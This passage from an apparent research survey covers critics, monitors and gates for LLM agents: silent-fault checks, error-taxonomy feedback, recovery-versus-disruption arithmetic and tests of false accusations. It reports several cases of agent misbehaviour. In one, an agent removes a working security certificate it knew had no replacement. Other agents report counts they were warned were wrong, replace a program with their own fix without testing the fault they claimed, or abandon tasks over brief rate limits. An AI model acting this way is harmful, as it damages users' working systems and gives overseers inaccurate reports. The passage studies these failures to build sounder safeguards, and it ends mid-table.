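Some faults leave a result that looks normal in every respect, as the ignored employee range did. To catch these, Dip and colleagues have the surrounding software send extra queries. The check rests on simple arithmetic. If $N(F)$ is the number of records that match a set of conditions $F$, $C$ is the last of those conditions, and $F'$ is the set without it, then

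$$N(F)+N(F'\land\neg C)=N(F').$$

Suppose a tool counts 40 buses this week, six of them on the 12th. It should then count 34 on the other days. If it ignores the date, it returns 40 for all three queries, so the counts for the 12th and the other days add up to 80 instead of 40. Software can use this mismatch to prove that something is wrong without having the correct counts.

Dip and colleagues found at least one kind of silent failure in 11 of 15 public research services, and one service returned a count 691 times too large. They then built a test in which agents count the records in a catalogue that match several conditions. The table gives the average share of wrong answers under silent faults for seven open-weight models.

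| Safeguard | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| A reviewer checks each call before it runs | 73.8% |
| Notices based on learned patterns, as in Outcome Monitors | 72.2% |
| Advice from a judge that sees only the transcript | 71.7% |
| Advice from a judge that also sees the extra queries | 71.2% |
| A warning based on the extra queries | 70.1% |
| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
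| The software withholds the suspect count | 1.7% |

The learned patterns were of little use here, because a wrong count looks like any other count. Only 3.5% of faulty runs violated them. A judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but also 13.9% of sound ones. The agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, although their stated confidence fell after a warning and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

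This seems to contradict Outcome Monitors, where advice alone helped a great deal. The difference is probably that its notices pointed to something the agent could do. In the counting test, asking again produced the same wrong number, and the agents tended to give a number unless they had permission not to. Even with permission, one model gave wrong answers 59% of the time.

Newer models had the same difficulty. With no safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a fault. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but with the same warning GPT-5.6 Terra gave wrong answers in 53.9% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 63.2%. Withholding the count reduced the rate to 1.4% or less for all three models.

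Withholding a result prevents a wrong answer but rarely leads to a correct one. The open-weight models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs with a fault, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that keep the arithmetic consistent. When Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the method, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and every remaining error came from a fault of this type.

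## Whether naming the type of error improves the feedback

The basic argument for giving critics a taxonomy is that an agent learns more from "premature invocation" than from "this search is wrong". But most experiments compare a system built around a list of error types with a system that has no list, and the list affects much more than the wording of the feedback.

### Four jobs for a list of errors

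Developers can use an error taxonomy to plant varied failures in training data, so that in the bus booking, the critic might train on premature searches as well as wrong cities. The critic can also use the taxonomy to decide what to look for in a record, such as whether the user has supplied every required detail. Its message to the agent can then include the name of the error, such as "premature invocation". The error type can also be used to select a repair, such as a stored instruction to ask for the missing detail.

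A list can do any of these jobs without the others. A critic might use it to notice the missing date, then write "The user has not given a date" without naming a type. An experiment that removes the list altogether can't show which job mattered, so each job needs its own comparison.

| Job | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the training failures | Errors planted evenly across the list, or planted on the bare instruction to add a mistake | The number of examples, the model that writes them, and the form of the labels |
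| Direct the critic's attention | A critic with a relevant list, or with an irrelevant list of equal length | The critic model, the record and the form of the message |
| Tell the agent what went wrong | The same critique with or without the name of the type | The errors found and the evidence quoted |
| Select a repair | A repair matched to the type, or one drawn at random from the same table | The errors found and the explanation |

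The irrelevant list serves as a placebo, since any extra instructions might make a critic read more carefully. The comparison of training data also needs a test on real errors, including some that are not on the list of error types. Otherwise the critic trained on that list has an unfair advantage.

### Three kinds of feedback for coding agents

SWE-PRM, a 2025 system for coding agents, provides the most direct comparison. Process reward models (PRMs) usually score the steps of an attempt, but SWE-PRM gives the agent feedback during the run. Its taxonomy covers inefficiencies such as redundant exploration, looping, and continuing after reaching a solution.

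*When Agents go Astray* compares feedback guided by this taxonomy with unguided feedback and with feedback that prescribes an action. The taxonomy-guided feedback worked better than both, raising success and shortening runs. With closed-source models as critics, the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose from 40.0% to 50.6%. The largest gains were on medium and hard tasks, and the feedback added as little as 20 cents in inference cost.

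The 10.6 points measure the value of having this critic at all. The taxonomy's contribution is the smaller gap between guided and unguided feedback. That gap combines two effects, because the list can change both what the critic looks for and what it writes. The shorter runs suggest that what the critic looks for matters. A critic with "looping" on its list is prompted to check whether the agent keeps running the same command, and an agent told about the loop can stop.

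### Why recommending an action can lower success

It seems odd that more specific advice should do worse. One explanation is that a recommendation replaces the agent's choice with the critic's. Suppose that, after reading a diagnosis, the agent picks a good next step with probability $p$. The critic recommends a good step with probability $q$, and the agent follows the recommendation with probability $c$. If obedience doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, the chance of a good step is

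$$cq+(1-c)p=p+c(q-p).$$

The recommendation therefore helps only if $q$ is greater than $p$. If the agent would choose well 60% of the time, the critic 50%, and the agent follows the recommendation 80% of the time, it lowers the chance of a good step from 60% to 52%. The same critic would help an agent that chose well only 30% of the time.

This may explain why Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, since Opus was far better at programming than the agent it advised. The agents in the SWE-PRM comparison started from 40%, so they probably made more good decisions that feedback could override.

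A bare instruction is harder for an agent to check than a named error. If a critic says that the agent has been editing the wrong file, the agent can compare this with what it has read. "Edit the other file" gives it less to compare. A recommended step may also be too narrow to help an agent that is drifting from its task.

### The same checkpoint with different lists

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, tested whether a list of error types should come from the agent's own failures. Their system, AdaMAST, drafts a taxonomy from records of an agent's runs. Four models then use the draft to label further runs, and the system revises the draft if their labels differ too often.

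A GPT-5 agent worked on 50 software issues in a coding scaffold called SWE-agent, reviewing its own work after exploring the project, after its first edits, and before submitting. The review had three versions, which differed only in what guided it. A separate test ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each issue in Claude Code, another coding scaffold.

| Guidance for the agent's review | GPT-5 in SWE-agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code |
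|---|---|---|
| No added review | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | – |
| MAST, a fixed list of 14 failure types | 68% | 67.3% |
| A list drawn from the agent's own runs | 70% | 70.7% |

With GPT-5, the agent solved five more issues when it stopped to reflect, four more with a fixed list, and one more with its own list. In a single run of 50 issues, differences of four and one could easily be chance. The Claude results are averages over 150 runs, but they don't include a free-text version, so they can't separate the value of a list from the value of an extra review.

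A test on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about figures in documents, isolates the effect of the taxonomy because both versions of the agent had the same checkpoint and only one had the taxonomy. The agent answered 69 of 133 questions correctly with the taxonomy and 59 without it. It got 20 questions right only with the taxonomy and ten only without it, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten. When answers within 5% of the correct figure also counted, the scores were 85 and 84. The taxonomy seems mainly to have helped the agent turn nearly right figures into exact ones.

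Even a relevant list doesn't make an agent act on every item. In the GPT-5 runs, untidy patch contents were the main failure in 13 cases without a review and in none with the agent's own list, but shallow, improvised testing rose from 12 cases to 14. An agent can easily tidy a patch when reminded, but it needs more than a reminder to work out how to test a fix properly.

How a critic uses the list of error types also matters. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues asked two Qwen models to predict whether a run had succeeded. Requiring the models to go through the taxonomy item by item and cite evidence before giving a verdict lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) by 13 to 24 points. A model told to look for every type of error may find something that resembles one of them. This fits the false alarms from critics that object too readily,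 and it suggests that a list works better as a reminder than as a checklist the critic must complete.

### Does the name itself matter?

Cemri and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the name alone, though in a different setting, where a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's program to improve it. They gave the rewriting model the same findings in one of three forms: taxonomy codes, a prose summary, or raw excerpts from the runs. On TheoremQA, a set of maths questions, the resulting agents averaged 56.7%, 61.1% and 56.7% respectively. Individual runs ranged from 50% to 70%, so these differences are within the noise, and the codes had no measurable advantage over the other two forms.

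This casts doubt on a more impressive result from the same setting, where taxonomy-coded feedback beat free-form reflection on all five benchmarks by 3.5 to 7.5 points. The free-form reflection was based on the previous program's score, while the taxonomy version also included quotations from failed runs and patterns across problems. The extra evidence could account for much of the gain. Cemri and colleagues attribute the taxonomy's value to building it once and reusing it, which is a practical advantage separate from better feedback.

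The experiments also tested error taxonomies from other fields. On 40 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, programs improved with the matching taxonomy averaged 37.8%, compared with 33.3% and 35.6% for taxonomies from other fields, a difference of one or two questions. When a judge chose the best of five finished attempts at command-line tasks, a taxonomy from olympiad problems did as well as the matching one or slightly better. The judge could ignore unhelpful criteria and rely on signs such as the number of errors in the record, so its success is weak evidence that the taxonomy helped.

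*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports a small benefit from sorting errors into types before writing an agent's standing instructions. When the method skipped the taxonomy and worked from ten sampled failures instead, accuracy on FOLIO, a logical reasoning test, fell by about two points. The full method may have done better because it sorted the errors or because it used more failures. Either way, the taxonomy helps the writer of the instructions decide what to cover, and the agent may never need the names of the error types.

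### Advice against a neutral reminder

A message from a critic also interrupts the agent. If the agent was about to stop, the interruption gives it another turn and implies that its work isn't finished. A fair test of advice therefore needs to compare it with a neutral reminder sent under the same conditions.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) used this control with agents working in a private copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent had to read files, check existing issues, create a new one, write a report and verify the result. The task supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the test measured whether the agent could carry out a procedure when tools failed. In some runs, the service blocked changes for one or five seconds, rejected the first three attempts, or withdrew permission partway through. In others, the agent received a forged verification.

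When an agent tried to finish too early, the neutral message told it to "Take one more ordinary turn using the existing task and conversation." The advice listed the remaining steps, told the agent to respect retry times, and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The advice didn't name a type of error, so the experiment is evidence about telling an agent what to do next, and only indirectly about error taxonomies.

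An earlier experiment shows why advice should be compared with a neutral reminder. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 44 of 144 runs with neither message, 93 with the reminder and 89 with advice. Without the reminder for comparison, the advice would have appeared to add 31 percentage points, but it did slightly worse than the reminder. Some of the reminder's gain came from luck or differences earlier in the run, because 14 of its 49 extra successes came in runs where the model received no reminder. On rate limits, a program that simply retried the call did as well as the reminder, with 46 successes out of 48.

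The main experiment had 1,944 planned runs across nine tasks, three models and three kinds of feedback, including an older form of advice. The table compares the newer advice with the neutral reminder. The differences come from matched pairs of runs, and the last column shows how much missing outcomes could change them.

| Model | Neutral reminder | Advice | Difference (points) | Possible range |
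|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because the marking was strict. A run had to produce the right files and also include the required reading and verification, which GPT-4.1 often skipped.

For GPT-4o mini, advice won two pairs and lost 20. All 20 losses involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. In each, the agent received the advice, called none of the six tools still available, and reported that the task was incomplete. It seems to have treated a short wait as a permanent block. The closing sentence of the advice seems the most likely cause, but the message also omitted how long to wait and which tool would make the missing change, and Gupta couldn't separate these possible causes.

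The size of the harm is uncertain because the nine tasks are closely related. If they are treated as independent, the probability of a difference this large by chance is 1.6%, but grouping them into their three scenarios raises that probability to 25%. The problem also appeared in a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model. There, the advice version won none of the 215 pairs and lost 17, all in cases where the server rejected the first few changes.

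### What changed when advice helped

Gupta later revised the recovery policy so that its advice also included information from the software's execution records, such as the number of an issue the agent had created without seeing the confirmation. With this advice, GPT-4o mini left the project in the correct state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with a neutral reminder. Half of the extra successes came in cases where a request had never been sent, and the other half in cases where a change had gone through but the response had been lost.

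The improvement carried over to six related tasks, where correct results rose from 142 to 161 out of 192, with one outcome unknown. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had no room to improve, because even with the neutral reminder they completed every recoverable case whose outcome was known.

The benefit seems to come more from outside evidence than from better wording. An agent that doesn't know whether its request went through may send it twice or give up, and it can't find out from an error label. Leaving out the issue numbers made little difference, with 47 successes out of 48 compared with 46, but the advice still contained other facts from the records.

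A more elaborate way of choosing the repair didn't help either. Gupta built an advisor that ranked possible next actions using the history of the run. In 18 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs with rejected changes, the agent succeeded six times with this advisor, eight times with a rule that always named the first feasible action, and seven times with a neutral reminder.

### Which jobs the evidence supports

Three systems described earlier add evidence about particular jobs. In the ToolCritic experiment, Hamad and colleagues found that a general description of the error type gave Claude 3 Sonnet less than half the benefit of the full critique. This supports telling the agent what went wrong, but with an explanation rather than a label. Vuddanti and colleagues found that recovery rates fell by 15 to 31 points without PALADIN's bank of repairs. This supports selecting a repair, although the bank matches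 each failure to a similar example and doesn't need the name of the failure's type. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie's critic without a taxonomy and still obtained large gains on some tasks, so none of the four jobs requires a list of error types.

The best argument for a taxonomy is that it guides the critic's attention. The SWE-PRM and OfficeQA results both support this, though the OfficeQA result is weak and neither fully separates the effect of guiding attention from the effect of the critic's message. A taxonomy could plausibly also make training failures more varied. Claude tended to repeat itself when it planted errors for ToolCritic, and a list of types could keep the kinds of error from becoming equally repetitive. But nobody tested this directly by comparing the resulting critic with one trained on errors planted without a list.

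### A decisive experiment

A better test would branch from saved records, as Caddie's training does, and give the agent a different message in each branch. The agent, earlier steps, tools and remaining budget would then be the same across branches, and running each branch several times would average out random variation.

To test the message, one critic would diagnose each record once, and the experimenters would turn that diagnosis into several versions:

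- a neutral reminder;
- the evidence and explanation without a type name;
- the same text with the correct type name;
- the same text with a wrong type name;
- the text with the correct name and a recommended repair.

All versions of the feedback should be about the same length. Gupta's most common advice was 74 words long and the neutral reminder was 24, so even that careful comparison varied length as well as content. Giving the wrong name for the error would show whether agents use the label or only the explanation. To test the repair, another version would attach a repair chosen at random from the same table.

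Testing whether a list of error types directs the critic's attention requires a separate comparison, because the diagnosis itself has to vary. The same critic would read each record with a relevant list, an irrelevant list or no list, and a program would remove any type names before the agent saw the result. Some records should contain no error, to test whether the list causes false alarms. Others should contain errors outside the list, to test whether it makes the critic miss them.

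The test would also have to be larger than most of those so far. If two versions give different outcomes on a share $\psi$ of tasks, and the true difference in success is $\delta$, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In the OfficeQA comparison, the outcomes differed on 30 of 133 questions, so $\psi$ is about 0.23. Detecting a five-point difference would then take about 700 tasks with one run each.

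## When a critic's intervention does more harm than good

A critic's intervention may save a run that was going to fail, but it may also derail one that was about to succeed. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how often each happens.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple account of this balance. Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks alone and then the same tasks with a critic, and let $p$ be the share it fails alone. The task recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic. The disruption rate $d$ is the share of the agent's unaided successes that become failures. The critic adds $prN$ successes and removes $(1-p)dN$, so the success rate changes by

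$$\Delta = pr-(1-p)d.$$

This is positive when $p(r+d)>d$, so the critic helps only if

$$p>p^*=\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these quantities in a pilot on 50 of ALFWorld's household tasks. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, failed 89% of the time alone. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold of $0.56/0.68\approx 0.82$. Since 0.89 is above that, the critic should help, and the expected gain is

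$$0.89\times 0.12-0.11\times 0.56\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points. The critic spoiled more than half of the successes, but there were few of them to spoil. With the same $r$ and $d$, an agent that failed half its tasks would gain 6 points from recoveries and lose 28 to disruptions, so its success rate would fall from 50% to 28%.

That second calculation is only an illustration, because $r$ and $d$ depend on the agent. The critic doesn't cause all of $d$, since an agent may complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt with no critic present. If every task had the same 11% chance of success and the critic did nothing, comparing runs with and without it would still give $r=0.11$ and $d=0.89$. The threshold would then be 0.89, which is the agent's failure rate, and the formula would correctly predict no change. For an agent with a 50% chance on every task, both rates would be 0.5. Developers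 therefore need to measure the rates on the agent and tasks they care about, ideally with a second unaided run for comparison.

The same arithmetic applies to any extra step in an AI system. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), one model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only ten right ones to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

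Reitich also shows that a critic has little room for error when the agent is strong. If the agent already succeeds 95% of the time, a critic that disrupts more than 1 in 19 of those successes (about 5%) lowers the overall success rate even if it rescues every failure, because there are only five failures to rescue for every 95 successes at risk.

### Repeated rounds

If a critic reviews the work again and again, the formula can run forward. Let $s_t$ be the success rate after round $t$. Each round keeps a share $1-d$ of the successes and rescues a share $r$ of the failures:

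$$s_{t+1}=(1-d)s_t+r(1-s_t)=r+(1-r-d)s_t.$$

If $r$ and $d$ stay constant, the solution is

$$s_t=s^*+(1-r-d)^t(s_0-s^*),\qquad s^*=\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

As long as $r$ and $d$ are not both 0 or both 1, the success rate tends to $s^*$ over repeated rounds, whatever its starting value. With the pilot's rates, $s^*$ is about 18%. An agent that starts at 11% rises to 15.5% after one round and 17% after two, while one that starts at 50% falls to 28% and then 21%. Since $s^*$ equals $1-p^*$, a single round helps exactly when the agent starts below $s^*$. The success rate tends to 100% only if the critic never spoils a success, which is one reason experiments with an oracle look so good.

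Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it over five rounds in which eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, revised their own answers without outside evidence. Rates estimated from a single round closely predicted accuracy in later rounds, and changing the starting accuracy didn't affect the final accuracy.

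The rates may not stay constant for a tool-using agent, though, because critics tend to fix the easy failures first. Suppose that half of 100 failures are easy, with an 80% chance of repair in each round, and the rest can't be repaired. The first round repairs 40 of the 100, but the second repairs only eight of the remaining 60, so $r$ falls from 40% to 13% although the critic hasn't changed. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a matching pattern in code repair, where models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly but struggled with logic errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revisions after the first added almost no new information.

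In Li's tests on maths problems, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept improving through the third round and corrected 68% and 61% of theirs. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but harder ones. If so, a stronger agent may have both a lower $p$ and a lower $r$, and each makes it harder for a critic to help.

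The derivation by Yang and colleagues also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer. An agent usually sees the whole record, including earlier critiques, so a third objection to the same search may affect it quite differently from the first. Some of an agent's actions also can't be undone.

### An accurate predictor that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a small model called Qwen3-0.6B, to predict whether a run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and labelled each step by the final outcome of its run. On unseen tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given a random step from a failed run and another from a successful run, the critic assigns the higher risk to the failed run's step 94% of the time.

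When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the action "may lead to task failure" and that the agent should reconsider. Neither intervention included an explanation of what was wrong. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

The table gives success rates for three agents. The ranges cover four variants: undoing or warning, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence.

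| Test and agent | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
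| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA, even the mildest intervention variant lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points. On ALFWorld, the best variant for Qwen raised its score by 2.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance but is close to the smallest effect the test could detect. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so its smaller differences are uncertain. But Qwen failed 81% of those tasks without a critic and still didn't benefit from one, so a high failure rate doesn't guarantee that a critic will help.

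The losses came from interrupting agents that were already right. In every disrupted run, the agent working alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic objected, and the agent began to search. The search triggered another objection, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

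### Why accuracy wasn't enough

It helps to split the two rates. If the critic affects only the runs it interrupts, then

$$r=Rg,\qquad d=fh,$$

where $R$ is the share of failing runs that it interrupts and $g$ the share of those that the interruption rescues. Likewise, $f$ is the share of successful runs that it interrupts, and $h$ the share of those that the interruption ruins. Better prediction can raise $R$ and lower $f$, but $g$ and $h$ depend on what the critic says and how the agent responds.

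The critic's predictions also seem to have been less useful in live runs than the AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78, so it must have repeatedly interrupted at least 36 that Qwen would have got right. These false alarms partly explain the "paradox". AUROC doesn't capture them because it measures how well a critic ranks cases, not how many successful runs it will interrupt at a particular threshold.

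Vasudev and colleagues also tested a critic with 14 billion parameters. It predicted failure no better than the small one, with an AUROC of 0.927 at best, probably because the training data lacked variety. They didn't try the larger critic in live runs. Changing the 60% threshold didn't help either, and Qwen scored between 43% and 54% at six different settings. When they interrupted Qwen at random, at the same rate as the critic did, it scored 49%, compared with 51% with the critic, so most of the harm came from being interrupted at all.

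Changing the wording of the feedback had mixed effects. In one variant, the agent's own model read the task and the flagged action, then wrote a longer message. This raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it scored unaided, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The model had no new evidence when it wrote the message, so these results don't show whether a well-informed diagnosis would help.

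With perfect prediction, the critic would interrupt only failing runs, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $pr$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this gain at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, which implies that undoing a step rescued only 11% to 18% of failures. Running the agent twice on every task and always choosing the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, but that also needs an oracle.

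These low ceilings apply to interruptions without advice. Caddie's critic, which does give advice, raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on one task by more than nine points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. A pilot that small can detect serious harm but not a modest benefit. The ALFWorld pilot figures are consistent with 150 runs that had 16 recoveries and nine disruptions, a gain of 4.7 points with a margin of error of about 6.5. The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the result on the full set of 202 tasks, but its rates imply a gain of about 8 points there, whereas undoing steps gained only one or two.

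### False accusations

How an agent responds to mistaken criticism, the $h$ in the formula, can matter a great deal. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured something close to $h$ with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks published in September. In every scored run, the original work is correct, but a message or project file then falsely blames it for a later problem. The workspace contains the reasons for the original work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the accusation, which may be on a provider's dashboard, for example. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

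In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch. No replacement exists, and removing the certificate would leave the website without a secure connection. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised both facts and removed the certificate anyway. Mao and colleagues measure the harm by replaying later events on the final state, in this case 60 attempts to connect.

They tested 14 models in Claude Code. The table gives six of them.

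| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok-4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models often cited evidence that the work was correct and then damaged it anyway, which accounts for more than half of Opus 5's damaging runs. Agents made poorer use of the evidence on work they had just finished and checked than on work they had inherited with a saved history. The rate of damage also varied with the surrounding software. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding tool.

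The highest figure, 60.06%, overstates the disruption rate to expect from an ordinary critic. Every run here starts out correct, and then the agent receives an accusation it can't check. A real critic would leave many correct runs alone, and some of its false alarms would be easy to refute. Most of the accusations also came from colleagues, managers or project files, which agents may trust more than a critic. Still, a critic's false alarm enters the record as text in much the same way, and many agents evidently don't require proof before changing something that works.

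### Reviewers that reject correct programs

In 2026, Jin and Chen reported that models rejected more correct programs when asked to explain a fault and propose a fix. By their scoring, the average false-rejection rate rose from 42% to 61%. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study that November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs were labeled correctly.

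The audit found that the original software had never run the assertions in one of its three sets of tests, and 79 programs that passed Farrag's first audit turned out to be defective. Many apparent false alarms were therefore correct.

| Labels | False rejections, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| After the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After further checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

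Asking reviewers for more than a verdict still produced more false alarms, but far fewer than the original study suggested. The lower false-alarm rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected.

A false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it. When reviewers rejected a program that still counted as correct after the further checks, 29% of their proposed fixes broke it or didn't run. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the program's tests. If a developer applied every fix automatically, $d$ would be about $0.059\times 0.29$, or 1.7%, and $r$ about 92%. The threshold $p^*$ would be about 2%, so the reviewer would help unless nearly all the programs were already correct.

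That is far from the ALFWorld threshold of 82%. These reviewers caught nearly all of the bugs planted in short functions and proposed specific repairs. Agents that book trips or edit large projects rarely make mistakes this self-contained.

When asked for an explanation and a fix, the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 3.8% of the audited programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. But a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct, even though it could run code. In almost every run where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it did not test whether the fault it had reported was real.

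### Training agents to accept only useful criticism

An agent can also learn to keep a correct answer under criticism and change a wrong one. In ReCrit, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the model that receives the criticism. It answers a science question, reads a comment that disagrees, agrees or simply asks it to check, and answers again. The comment contains no information about the right answer, so its tone is no guide. The reward depends on both answers:

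$$R=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{wrong, then right}\\ +0.6 & \text{right, then right}\\ -0.1 & \text{wrong, then wrong}\\ -1 & \text{right, then wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Giving up a right answer lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it, while fixing a wrong answer raises the reward by 1.1 compared with leaving it wrong. A reward based only on the final answer would give both changes equal weight.

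Xu and colleagues report the changes at each stage of building the system with Qwen3.5-9B. Dividing these changes by the number of answers that were initially wrong or right gives approximate values of $r$ and $d$, averaged over three question sets.

| Version | $r$ | $d$ | Threshold $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5% | 6% | 54% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 7% | 8% | 54% |
| Full reward and training | 15% | 4% | 19% |
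| With an added model that settles the final answer | 25% | 10% | 28% |

The ordinary reward made the model more likely to change its answer but did not improve its choice of when to do so. ReCrit's reward tripled the recovery rate and lowered the disruption rate. The final stage then raised both rates. The resulting model had the highest accuracy after criticism, 55.6% compared with 45.4% for the untrained model, but it also spoiled more right answers than the untrained model. A developer who cares most about protecting finished work might prefer to skip the final stage.

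All the questions were multiple choice, and the model used no tools. An agent that has learned to defend its answers to such questions may not have learned to defend its decisions during a task, such as one about a security certificate. But the results show that training can change how a model responds to criticism without making it ignore all criticism.

### Evidence rules and gates

Developers can protect correct work without training. Mao and colleagues tried a written rule that the agent must find new evidence in the workspace that it can check independently before deleting or reversing verified work. They also tried a gate in the surrounding software that blocks such an action until the agent cites evidence or a user confirms the action again. A third version applies the gate only when the recent record suggests that the agent is accepting blame or neglecting evidence.

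Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four coding tools damaged correct work in 41.9% of unprotected runs. The written rule reduced this to 13.2%, the full gate to 11.9% and the selective gate to 10.8%. The rule was better at stopping agents from accepting blame, while the gates could stop an agent that had already accepted it.

Since every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, an agent that ignored all criticism would never damage the work. The experiment therefore shows that these safeguards reduce $d$, but it doesn't measure their effect on $r$. A fair test would mix true and false criticism. Strictly requiring evidence from the workspace could block a justified correction when the evidence is elsewhere. In the bus booking, for example, a critic may be right that the date is wrong even though only the user can confirm it. A sensible gate would let the agent ask the user.

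### Learning when to intervene

Li and colleagues, in *From Uncertainty to Action*, train a system to predict whether an intervention will help, rather than whether the agent will fail. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and intervened separately at every step except the last. At each step they tried self-reflection, a critic that could check things in a copy of the environment, a stronger model that chose the next action, and advice based on past failures. They then let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 outcomes.

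On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues calculated the agent's uncertainty from its word probabilities. This uncertainty gave some indication of which runs would fail but was a poor guide to where an intervention would help. Judged errors tended to come in the last third of a recoverable run, whereas interventions helped most in the middle.

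Their system, VoS, therefore learns from the measured outcomes. It estimates the value $\hat V(t)$ of intervening at each step, meaning the expected change in the final score, and intervenes only if

$$\max_t \hat V(t)\ge\theta.$$

Li and colleagues set $\theta$ so that the system would disturb no more than a chosen share of the successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. This version reviews a finished run and rolls it back to the best step, while a live version intervenes at the first step whose estimated value reaches $\theta$. Both versions use the advice based on past failures.

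| Test and agent | Alone | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
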